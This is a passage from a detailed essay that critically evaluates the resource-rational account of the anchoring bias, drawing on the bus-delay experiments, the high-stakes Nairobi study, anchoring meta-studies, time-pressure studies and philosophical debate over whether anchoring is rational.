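Lieder and colleagues point out that people's answers in the first experiment might only look as if they came from adjusting an anchor. They ran the second experiment to check this, reasoning that if people do anchor in this task, a different anchor should shift their predictions. The predictions did shift, with an average predicted delay of 12.06 minutes after the high anchor and 10.03 minutes after the low one.

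The shift was reliable but small. If delays are measured from the first bus's scheduled time, and the two buses were 20 minutes apart as in Jacob's scenario, the anchors on the screen were delays of 3 and 23 minutes. The 2-minute gap between predictions then gives an anchoring index of about 10%, compared with just under 50% in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment.

The fitted lines instead put the starting points at 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, far from the anchors of 3 and 23, and the relative adjustment at 30% and 27%. The method should produce this result if people mostly report their best predictions, because its estimate of the anchor is then close to their average prediction. Since a fitted line passes through the averages, these figures also imply that the actual delays averaged about 10.5 minutes. If people started from the anchors they saw, those who started at 3 minutes and predicted 10.03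 covered 94% of the distance to 10.5, and those who started at 23 and predicted 12.06 covered 88%.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the costs changed how far people moved from those anchors. The slope was 44.4% when only errors were costly, so unless people overshot, the predictable share of the variation must be at least that large. The average slope over the four conditions was 32.7%, so on average people covered at most 74% of the distance (32.7 ÷ 44.4). That would leave at least 26% of the 20-minute gap between the anchors, more than 5 minutes, but the predictions differed by only 2 minutes. The slopes' wide margins of error could account for part of the mismatch.

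A simpler explanation is that most people may have started from the usual delay, as in the first experiment, rather than from the number they had just seen, and adjusted it for the day's arrival time. Charging for errors would then make people adjust more for the arrival time, and charging for time would make them adjust less. This is still adjustment that depends on costs, but it is weak evidence about the pull of a provided anchor.

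The direct test would compare the gap between predictions after high and low anchors across the four conditions. If people stop adjusting earlier when the time cost is high, the gap should be wider in those conditions. Lieder and his co-authors tested the slopes instead, although they had the data to test the gap. They noticed that the costs seemed to matter less after the high anchor.

### Free time and free errors

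When time was costly and errors were not, participants earned the most by clicking anywhere at once. A model that counts only the points predicts no adjustment, but the slopes were 19.6% and 24.5%. When errors were costly and time was free, the model predicts that people keep searching until they have nothing left to gain. But in the first experiment the median response took about two seconds or less in every condition.

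Participants probably had costs beyond those the experimenters set. They may have wanted to be right even without payment, and they could have spent the time on other work. Where the first experiment charged for time, the rate was 30 points, or 0.3 cents, per second. An online worker who could earn $6 an hour elsewhere loses another 0.17 cents per second, more than half that charge, so time was not free in any condition.

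Private costs explain why people adjusted somewhat even when errors carried no penalty, and stopped early even when time was not charged for. They also make it impossible to calculate the best stopping point, because the experimenters know only the costs they added. The minimum score of zero complicates the calculation further. An error of 20 units lost no more points than an error of 10, and someone who had spent 3.4 seconds under the time charge had no points left to lose. The paper compares conditions with each other rather than comparing people's stopping points with the best ones.

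The experiments used only two levels of each cost. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that people might therefore have only two ways of estimating, a quick one and a careful one, and switch between them. Their model predicts that the number of adjustments changes gradually. Four or five levels of time cost would have separated these possibilities, because people with two modes would jump from one slope to another as the cost rose. (The separate comparison of models fitted to these data favoured rational adjustment, but it has the same two levels to work with.)

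The experiments establish that people give up accuracy to save time when time is costly, and take more care when errors are costly. Two groups did this for prizes of about a cent per trial. The experiments also establish that an irrelevant comparison shifts predictions by about two minutes even after people have seen many examples. They do not show that people covered only 30% of the distance from the provided anchors, that the costs changed how strongly those anchors biased predictions, or that anyone stopped at the best point.

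In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler and his co-authors come close to some of these objections. They say the bus task is so unlike ordinary anchoring experiments that it is hard to tell whether its effects are anchoring at all. But they do not mention the best reasons for that doubt, which are the slopes and the mismatch between the anchors shown and the anchors inferred.

### A month's income for a right answer

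The bus experiments paid participants only cents, and economists have long suspected that biases would disappear if the stakes were high enough. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large rewards. About 615 of the students answered questions on anchoring, one of the four biases studied.

The anchor was random, and the students could see this. Each student entered the last digit of their phone number. If it was 4 or lower, the anchor was the first two digits of their year of birth, 19 or 20. Otherwise the anchor was 100 minus that number, 81 or 80. The students then said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was more or less than the anchor, and estimated the quantity. All the answers lay between 0 and 100.

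Some questions carried no bonus. On others, students could earn either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings, more than the typical student in the sample earned in a month, for an answer within 2 of the correct value. The comparison between the two bonuses is more reliable than a comparison with no bonus, because Enke and his co-authors assigned the bonuses at random, whereas the questions without a bonus always came first.

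With the standard bonus, raising the anchor by one point raised the estimate by 0.49 points, an anchoring index of about 49%. With a bonus a hundred times as large, the index was 1.7 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 8 points. That margin of error allows a true fall of up to roughly 15 points, to 34%. Students took the stakes seriously, spending 24% longer on each anchoring question with the large bonus (about 121 seconds) than with the standard one (98 seconds).

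Enke and colleagues say in a footnote that multiplying the value of accuracy by 100 directly tests the resource-rational model's mechanism, and that the model fails the test. The formula for the best stopping point supports them, because it makes the remaining bias proportional to the relative cost of a step. The bias should therefore have fallen to a hundredth of its size.

The large bonus should have been enough to justify some more thought, even though it was all or nothing and a smaller bias would only slightly raise the chance of winning. Suppose a student's beliefs about an answer have a standard deviation of 20, and the anchor has pulled the estimate 15 points from their best guess. Removing the pull raises the chance of winning from about 6% to 8%. Only one of the student's two questions counted for payment, so this is worth about 1.3 cents with the standard bonus and $1.27 with the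 large one, which is about a third of what a typical student in the sample earned in a day.

A better defence is that people search slowly when they know little, so payment should help less with provided anchors. But this is hard to reconcile with the response times. At ten adjustments a second, the rate that Lieder and his co-authors guessed in 2012, 24 extra seconds allow 240 more adjustments. Even if each adjustment left 98% of the bias in place, less than 1% would remain after 240.

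The search would have to be far slower than that. If each step left 99.9% of the bias, the extra time would have lowered the index only from 49% to about 39%, and a fall of that size could have gone undetected. But then the hundredfold bonus would have justified about 4,600 more steps, or nearly eight minutes of thought per question, and students added less than half a minute. The model therefore predicts either that the extra time should have removed the bias or that students should have thought for much longer than they did. It can fit the results only if the students spent the extra time on something else, such as rereading the question, or if they were adjusting toward a value that the anchor had already shifted.

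Enke and his co-authors favour another explanation, that people do not know how to do better. The students' confidence in their answers hardly rose with the stakes, which suggests they did not expect extra effort to help much. Across all the biases in the study, one more minute on a problem was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. The researchers also asked 68 people with training in experimental economics to predict the results, and they expected more improvement than the study found. On average, they predicted that performance would improve by 25% from no bonus to the standard bonus, and by another 25% from the standard bonus to the large one.

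The students in Nairobi and the people making forecasts about bus passengers faced different problems. In the bus task, people had seen dozens of examples, had the relevant information on the screen, and learned the right answer after every trial, so a little more care helped immediately. People estimating the distance to Jupiter have no such information to examine. This suggests that the costs of time and error govern how people use information in front of them, but matter much less when people have to estimate from vague knowledge. Most demonstrations of anchoring involve such vague knowledge.

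### Payment across many studies

Studies that pay participants for accuracy tend to find smaller anchoring effects, but the 1,968-person experiment in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, in which the researchers varied payment themselves, found little or no difference. The experiment is stronger evidence because studies that pay may differ from others in many ways. For example, they may be more likely to use random anchors, which were also associated with smaller effects in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. Together with the Nairobi result, the experiment makes it likely that payment does little to reduce the effect of provided anchors in the usual procedure.

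In the 1,968-person experiment, telling people whether the answer was above or below the anchor also had little or no effect. Simmons and colleagues had found a large drop in the anchoring index when people knew the direction, and Lieder and colleagues counted this among the findings their model explains.

Memory load did increase anchoring there, which is hard to reconcile with the null result for payment. In the resource-rational model, a harder search and a lower reward both raise the cost of a step relative to the cost of error, so doubling the cost of a step should have the same effect as halving the cost of error. If load affects anchoring and payment doesn't, load probably does something besides raising the cost of a step. It could make people forget relevant facts, or make them take fewer steps in the same time.

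*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* nevertheless concludes that the overall pattern fits anchoring and adjustment, along with accounts based on noise in people's judgments, better than it fits selective accessibility. More extreme anchors had larger effects, and people who thought they knew more about a quantity showed smaller ones. The resource-rational model makes these predictions, but so do other adjustment theories. It adds the claim that the bias depends on the costs of time and error, and the metastudy's results support that claim least when it comes to payment.

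*The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) combines the raw estimates from 96 studies that used at least two anchors, with one estimate per row. Meta-analyses work with averages, but this format also lets researchers look at how one person's estimates on different questions are related. They could also use the data to test the resource-rational model more strictly, by fitting a single step size to many experiments at once instead of a new one for each. They would still need some measure of what people believed before they saw the anchors.

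The resource-rational model implies that people who value their time more should show more bias on every question. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that scores for individual susceptibility are mostly very unreliable. A person who scores high on one set of questions may well score low on the next, which limits what the pooled estimates can show about individuals.

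This doesn't count against the model, which predicts a lot of noise in single estimates because each is the end of a random search. But it makes correlations between anchoring scores and traits such as patience or intelligence poor evidence about costs. The same problem affects the bus experiments, in which Lieder and colleagues estimated a slope for each person in each condition, using only ten predictions per anchor in the second experiment. Such noise makes an effect of costs harder to find, so it can't easily explain the effect they found.

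### Time pressure

Charging people for time or limiting it should cut their search short. Before 2025 the evidence on time limits was thin. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reviews the earlier work, none of which was preregistered. Yik and co-authors (2019) had people judge the feelings of story characters, and those in a hurry stayed closer to the anchor, but only when it was high. Zong and Guo (2022) found no effect of time pressure on consumers' price judgments. In a 2006 study, numbers shown too briefly to notice affected price estimates only under time pressure, but a later attempt failed to reproduce even the basic effect.

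The four studies that Röseler and his co-authors added were preregistered.

| Task | People | Time allowed | Anchoring | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River lengths | 180 | about two minutes in all, or no limit | strong | none detected |
| Distances between cities | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds per question | reversed | none detected |
| Counting letters | 60 | 1 second per question, or no limit | none | none detected |
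| Classic quiz questions | 368 | 7 seconds per question, or no limit | strong | none detected |

Across the four studies combined, the estimated correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Two of those studies lacked ordinary anchoring, so the evidence for this apparently precise zero comes from the other two, which used rivers and quiz questions.

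The river study is a weaker test than it first appears, because people with a time limit spent about as long on each river as people without one, roughly nine seconds. Those with the limit took 124 seconds in total, but most of them answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions. Those without it took 266 seconds, and nearly all of them answered every question. People with the limit said they felt more time pressure, but not that they had hurried more. If they thought about each river for as long as everyone else, the resource-rational model predicts the same bias in both groups, which is what the study found.

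In the quiz study, people in a hurry spent less than half as long on each question. If they also took half as many adjustment steps, an anchoring index of 50% would become 71%, and the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups would be about 40% wider. Judging by the spread of the estimates, the study had roughly an even chance of detecting an increase of that size. Its result is therefore evidence against a large effect of time pressure but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

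The study of city distances, which set a separate time limit for each question, was the closest to the bus experiments. The length of the limit made almost no difference to how far people adjusted (an effect of −0.045 standard deviations between the shortest and longest limits). However, participants could click only in the last two seconds, so they had to answer quickly whatever the limit. The red marker that showed the anchor on the line may also have pushed their answers away from the anchor.

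The time limits may also have been too long. In the bus task people typically answered within about two seconds, enough for some 20 steps at ten adjustments a second. If people usually finish adjusting that soon, a limit of four or seven seconds would rarely interrupt them. Only the letter-counting study used a limit as short as one second, and it had 60 participants and showed no anchoring. Röseler and his co-authors concede that a theory of adjustment can always avoid refutation in this way if it does not say how long a step takes, though they think it implausible that adjustment is too fast for all four designs. The same objection applies to the resource-rational model until someone measures how long a step takes.

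## Whether the bias is rational

People might cut a search short because time is costly and still be wrong to stop where they do. Lieder and colleagues argue that people are roughly right. They divide anchoring into two parts that could be irrational, the choice of a starting number and the adjustment away from it. They defend the adjustment with their model and the starting number with less formal arguments. Their case needs four premises:

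1. A person making an estimate should aim for a small error, after allowing for the cost of the time spent.
2. The mind can improve an estimate only by small steps, and each step takes time.
3. People start from a sensible number.
4. People take about the best number of steps.

If all four hold, the remaining bias is a consequence of a sensible policy, and people who worked longer to remove it would be worse off.

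Resource-rational analysis leaves open what counts as a cost. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, who had proposed a very similar method in 2009, responded to Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article on the method with a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They warned that assuming rationality teaches researchers less if they can choose the costs freely. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that the method needs a theory of what people value. The anchoring model counts only time and error. But someone who mainly wants to avoid a ridiculous answer, for example, does well to stay near a number that somebody else has just mentioned. Their bias would be sensible for a reason unrelated to how long they search.

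### Why not start from one's own guess?

A person who has just seen a wheel stop at 65 could have answered the question without the wheel. To learn what people believed, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman asked them for their best guesses, and people gave them. If people can produce a best guess in a few seconds, they could start from that guess, or just report it, and the anchor would have no effect.

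Lieder and colleagues suggest that retrieving a new starting number from memory may face the same limits as adjusting. An unprompted guess would then also be the result of a short search, starting from a number the person had to think of first. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the simulations, which treat unprompted guesses as the centre of the posterior, as if no starting number had influenced them.

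Whether people should ignore an anchor and think of a better starting number depends on how slowly their search moves. If each step leaves 80% of the bias, starting with half the bias saves about three steps, or 0.3 seconds at ten steps a second, so thinking of a better number is worthwhile only if it is almost instantaneous. If each step leaves 98%, the better start saves 34 steps, or more than three seconds. A good starting number therefore helps slow searchers most, and in the model those are the people who know least. Lieder and colleagues reply that such people lack the knowledge to find a better anchor, while people who could find one will adjust far enough from a bad one anyway. They call this argument speculative.

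The argument that the bias is rational is stronger than it looks for the usual laboratory anchors. Suppose that each person's posterior is as wide as the spread of other people's estimates. An anchor at the 85th percentile then lies about one standard deviation above the mean. Someone who simply repeated it would be off by 1.19 standard deviations on average. Someone who ignored it and reported one fair sample from their own posterior would be off by 1.13, only slightly less. Group averages can still show a large bias when each person has lost little accuracy, because the errors of people who sample fall on both sides and cancel out, whereas people who start from the same anchor err in the same direction.

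The same calculation shows that people should drop absurd anchors. Someone who repeated an anchor three standard deviations from the mean would be off by 3.0 standard deviations. Lieder and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Rüdiger Pohl in which the bias disappeared when people found the anchor implausible. Yet students who had considered whether Gandhi died at 140 guessed a higher age than those who had considered whether he died at 9.

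A strategy is resource-rational only if it does at least as well as every other strategy the brain could carry out. Lieder and colleagues compare only different numbers of steps within one algorithm, so they also do not show that small steps are the best a human mind can do.

Assuming rationality does not tell researchers which limits people have. Adam Sanborn, Nick Chater and two co-workers made this point using errors in judging the probability of combined events. Psychologists have explained these errors by saying that people average probabilities, follow the rules of quantum probability, or draw a few samples. Each explanation has a rational justification, because averaging copes well with noise, quantum probability needs fewer mental representations, and brief sampling saves time. Sanborn and his co-authors favour sampling but say only experiments can decide between the three.

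People may also be able to reach an answer with less computation than it takes to adjust from a distant number. In work that Lieder and Griffiths describe, the philosopher Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman calculated that a reasoner with limited resources should often ignore all but the one to three most relevant variables. Someone who simplified a question that much might be able to work out a best guess directly.

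### A wheel and a social security number

Anchors that people find for themselves are easy to defend because they come to mind quickly, are relevant, and usually lie near the right answer. Anchors that someone else provides can be irrelevant and far off. In a 2003 study by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. Lieder and colleagues grant that this appears irrational, but they give four reasons why the habit behind it may serve people well overall.

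One reason it may be rational to start from the anchor is that a cooperative experimenter would mention only relevant numbers. Lieder and colleagues add that a questioner who wants to learn as much as possible will ask about a value near the middle of what they think is likely. They make a weaker argument for numbers from a wheel of fortune. Participants can assume that the experimenter would not ask a question with an obvious answer, so being asked about a number is evidence that it is plausible, even if the number was random.

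Being asked about a number is evidence that the number is plausible only if participants think the experimenter would have dropped the question had the wheel landed on an implausible one, rather than asking about whatever came up. The argument is weaker still for social security numbers, because the experimenter chooses the procedure before knowing anyone's digits. The experimenter may know an item's usual price, but doesn't know better than the participants how much they would be willing to pay.

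Another reason to start each thought from the last is that successive thoughts usually concern the same subject. Someone who runs out of time while multiplying eight numbers is right to work from the partial product. But the habit helps only if people can tell a related number from an unrelated one. They sometimes can. In Strack and Mussweiler's study, considering the height of the Brandenburg Gate barely changed students' estimates of its width.

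Lieder and colleagues also point out that the anchor may be the only number in mind. Related ideas come to mind quickly and automatically, while suppressing them takes time and effort. This may well be true, but it changes the argument. If people can't help starting from 65, the starting point is a limit of the mind rather than a choice, and only what they do next could be judged rational or not.

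Their last reason is that people's own beliefs may be wrong and the anchor closer to the truth. They cite the date of Attila's defeat, which people without an anchor placed about 500 years too late on average, and say that the anchor was usually closer. But the anchors came from the last three digits of telephone numbers and ran from 400 to 1399. If those digits are evenly spread, the anchor was closer for only about 55% of people. The students also had no way of knowing whether their anchor was closer. If their beliefs resembled those in the later survey, they should have expected their best guess to be off by about 320 years and a random anchor by about 400.

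Lieder and colleagues conclude that anchor choice may be well adapted to everyday life, where anchors are more relevant than in the laboratory, and that everyday biases are probably much milder. In 2012, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman had expected more bias on difficult everyday problems. Relevant anchors could reduce bias while difficulty increases it, but the papers do not compare the sizes of these effects.

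Everyday anchors can also come from people with opposing interests. In his commentary, the philosopher David Spurrett pointed out that much of the living world consists of rivals, and that plants and animals often hide or misrepresent what they are. He was discussing the effort of judging what things are worth, but the point also applies to anchors. A seller who names a high price has chosen the number to influence the buyer, and would benefit if the buyer habitually started from it.

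Lieder and colleagues call the rationality of anchor choice "still an open question". They propose giving people one relevant and one irrelevant anchor to see which they use. They also propose making a good anchor easier to think of, to see whether an implausible one then has less pull. Their second bus experiment comes close to such a test, because participants already knew the usual delay, and the arbitrary times they saw moved their predictions only slightly. This suggests that people prefer a good starting point when they have one, and that the wheel influences mainly people who have nothing better.

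### The cost of deciding when to stop

Someone who worked out the best number of steps before every estimate would spend more time on the calculation than it could save. Lieder and Griffiths argue that nobody does this, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already produced good strategies for people to use. They add that these processes are limited too, so people's strategies will not be perfect.

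In *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of his doctoral dissertation, Lieder describes how people might learn which strategy to use. A person uses features of a problem to predict how well each strategy would do and how long it would take, then picks the one with the best balance of the two. Experience improves the predictions. In his experiments with Griffiths, people learned to think more if they began by thinking too little, and less if they began by thinking too much.

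People can come fairly close to the best strategy. Lieder found that people choosing between bets were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. In a planning task that he and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent, though they agreed with the best strategy only 55% of the time. The anchoring papers give no such percentage.

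There are two reasons to doubt that learning fixes the number of adjustments as well. First, people learn how much to think by finding out how well they did, and hardly anyone finds out how far off their guess about the length of a river was. Second, the exact number of steps makes little difference to the total cost. Take again an anchor 4 units from the answer, steps that each leave 80% of the bias, and a cost of 0.3 per step. Five steps is best, with a total cost of 2.81, and any number from three to eight comes within 10% of that. But the bias left is 2.05 after three steps and 0.67 after eight, a threefold difference. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that when many strategies do almost equally well, adaptation need not produce the best one. So people can easily be nearly rational in this sense, but we can infer little from that about how biased they should be.

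The argument is harder to reconcile with the stakes of real decisions. Lieder and colleagues suggest that anchoring may reflect the best balance of speed and accuracy when errors do little harm, as in most laboratory tasks. But they cite studies of anchoring in salary negotiations and criminal sentencing. Suppose someone is working out what salary to ask for, values their time at $30 an hour, and loses a dollar for every dollar they are off. At ten adjustments a second, each one costs them less than a tenth of a cent. If each removes 20% of the remaining bias, they should keep adjusting until less than half a cent of bias is left. Someone who is unsure of the right salary by about $5,000 loses less from a small bias and can stop sooner, but should still get within $10 of their best guess. Even if each adjustment removed only 0.1% of the remaining bias, they should get within $100.

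An employer's offer is also a clue, so some movement towards it is reasonable. The time it takes to keep adjusting can explain at most a trivial part of the remaining movement.

In another commentary, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that people often balance effort and results badly, citing careless drivers and people who died taking selfies. Lieder and Griffiths replied that choosing the perfect amount of thought every time would take even more computation than making perfect decisions. They added that even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes think too long, so critics should judge a mental strategy by its average results over all the situations a person meets. This is a fair answer to isolated anecdotes, but it is less convincing for anchoring, which appears in both trivial quizzes and important decisions,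 and which hardly changed in Nairobi when the prize exceeded a month's income.

### A cost for every stopping point

Several commentators worried that resource-rational analysis makes it too easy to conclude that people are rational, because researchers may revise their assumptions about people's limits when a model fits badly. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev wrote that, for most experimental tasks, assumptions that make people look close to rational are not too difficult to find. He argued that researchers would have to set every number in the model beforehand to support a claim about human rationality.

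A researcher who knows only where people stopped can always find a penalty per step that makes stopping there optimal. If the anchor is 4 units away and each step leaves 80% of the bias, the formula for the best number of steps makes stopping after two steps optimal when the penalty is 0.57. Stopping after five steps is optimal at a penalty of 0.29, after ten at 0.10, and after twenty at 0.01.

The psychologist Cvetomir Dimov said that the main obstacle to the method is measuring people's mental limits. Lieder and Griffiths replied that assuming optimal behaviour helps solve this problem, because researchers can then infer the limits from what people do. This is a legitimate way to form hypotheses about the limits, but limits inferred this way can't also be evidence that people behave optimally.

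Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that researchers invoke a different limit for each topic, such as time for decisions and storage for memory, which makes it easy to invent an explanation to suit each case. They proposed a single limit instead, the amount of information a mental channel can carry. Lieder and Griffiths answered that not all limits concern information storage, since a shortage of time is different from a small memory, and that their method already requires researchers to ground or test each limit empirically.

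Another exchange shows how flexible rational explanations can be even when they assume no cognitive limits. Eric Mandelbaum and three co-authors described an illusion with three boxes of the same size, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. People say the heavy box feels heavier alone than when they lift all three together, which is impossible. Lieder and Griffiths reproduced the illusion with a simple model in which a person combines noisy impressions of volume and density with reasonable expectations about both, then multiplies the two. Their model may be right, but if even an impossible judgment can be explained as rational inference, a rational explanation of anchoring is not surprising in itself.

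Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this. They call the freedom to revise assumptions a double-edged sword, and recommend measuring limits independently or testing a model on findings it was not designed to explain. They say researchers can treat the resulting strategy as a standard for how people should reason only after establishing the limits empirically. The anchoring model does not yet meet that condition, because Lieder and his co-authors fitted its costs to people's answers. The bus experiments come closer, but they tested only the direction in which people respond to costs.

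Differences between people provide another independent test, if intelligence is a rough measure of mental capacity. If limited capacity caused the bias, abler people should show less of it, since they could adjust faster. But the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who argues that people often reason worse than they could with the minds they have, reported with Richard West in 2008 that anchoring effects had little relation to cognitive ability. This evidence is not decisive, because people who score high on aptitude tests may not adjust faster. The finding does suggest that the relevant limit, if there is one, is not general intelligence.

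In his dissertation summary, Lieder writes that anchoring reflects the rational use of finite time, and that he has refuted the common view that it shows people to be fundamentally irrational. Lieder and Griffiths are more modest in their reply to the commentaries, where they write that "proving people to be rational has never been the goal". They agree with Rahnev that optimality is an assumption for finding good hypotheses about the mind, and that a successful model shows that the assumption is useful, not that it is true. On this view, the anchoring model's success would show that people search in roughly this way, but leave open whether they should.

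### Four distinctions

The dispute is also about what "rational" means. Lieder and colleagues say definitions of rationality differ in four ways, and they classify their own definition and the one they attribute to Tversky and Kahneman as follows.

| Distinction | Tversky and Kahneman | Resource-rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Does it judge beliefs or actions? | beliefs | actions |
| Does it judge the reasoning or its outcome? | reasoning | reasoning |
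| Does it allow for limited computing capacity? | no | yes |
| Does it judge one task or a whole environment? | one task | environment |

They argue that a realistic standard has to differ from the older one in all three respects. Allowing for limited capacity is the easiest change to accept, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. The move from tasks to environments is more troublesome, because someone has to decide which environment counts. Lieder and colleagues use an experiment's set of questions as the environment when they calculate the best number of steps for it, but everyday life when they defend starting from a wheel's number. People could adapt their effort to an experiment within minutes and still choose anchors out of long habit, but they do not argue for this. Without such an argument, one could excuse almost any mistake by choosing a suitable environment.

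The philosopher Matteo Colombo asked why people ought to think as resource-rationality prescribes. Philosophers have several arguments for maximising expected utility and for following the laws of probability. One is that a person whose beliefs break those laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Colombo doubted that these arguments carry over to resource-rationality. If the standard rests instead on survival and reproduction, he wanted evidence that people who follow it survive and reproduce better.

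Suppose anchoring leads someone to value a bottle of wine at $20 after seeing a high number and at $12 after seeing a low one. A trader could sell them the bottle for $19 after the high number and buy it back for $13 after the low one, leaving them $6 poorer. A defender of resource-rationality can reply that such traders are rare, and that constantly guarding against them would take more effort than the losses justify. This is a good reply if it is true, but it means that whether anchoring is rational depends on facts about the world, such as how often other people choose the numbers we see.

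Lieder and Griffiths answered Colombo that the authority of resource-rationality comes from expected utility theory, because a resource-rational mind gets the most utility that its limits allow. They advised judging each person relative to their own goals, limits and surroundings. They gave the same answer to the philosopher Christopher Kalbach, who accused them of deriving how people ought to think from how evolution has made them think. Kalbach argued that, by their standard, Galileo would be irrational for working so hard on remote truths, and a cartoon character who thinks the stars are fireflies would be rational. Lieder and Griffiths replied that thousands of hours of astronomy can be completely rational for someone who values knowledge enough. By the same reasoning, stopping after a few seconds is a mistake for a participant who badly wants the right answer, but not for an indifferent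 one who gives the same answer.

### A sensible process and a biased belief

Lieder and colleagues say that anchored estimates are statistically biased, but that people may be reasoning as they should, so anchoring may not be a cognitive bias. Lieder and Griffiths go further and propose redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource-rationality. Under that definition, showing that anchoring makes good use of time also shows that it is not a cognitive bias.

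The proposal obscures a useful distinction between what a person reports and what they believe. In the model, the wheel changes only the number a person reports, not their posterior. Giving 45% may be perfectly reasonable if it is just a quick answer to an unimportant question. But if the person now believes 45%, their belief depends on the spin of a wheel, which isn't evidence even if relying on it saves time.

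The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes how it is rational to inquire from what it is rational to believe. Someone who stops inquiring early may have inquired well and still hold a poorly supported belief. A doctor who uses a quick test because the thorough one takes a week may be right to do so, but should not treat the result as certain. Similarly, a person who has made a hurried estimate should be ready to drop it. People who know about anchoring have another reason to doubt their estimates, because they can predict before seeing the anchor that a high number will raise their answer.

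The anchoring model also counts only the error of a single answer, so its optimal amount of thought is too small for any estimate that people will use again. Anchors have affected how much people valued goods eight weeks later, so people do not always discard an anchored answer. In their reply to Lewis and Howes, Lieder and Griffiths write that a person's beliefs after a judgment have value because they inform later decisions. In the example where each step leaves 80% of the bias, someone who expects to rely on an estimate ten times should take about ten more steps than someone who needs it once, and should end up with a tenth of the bias.
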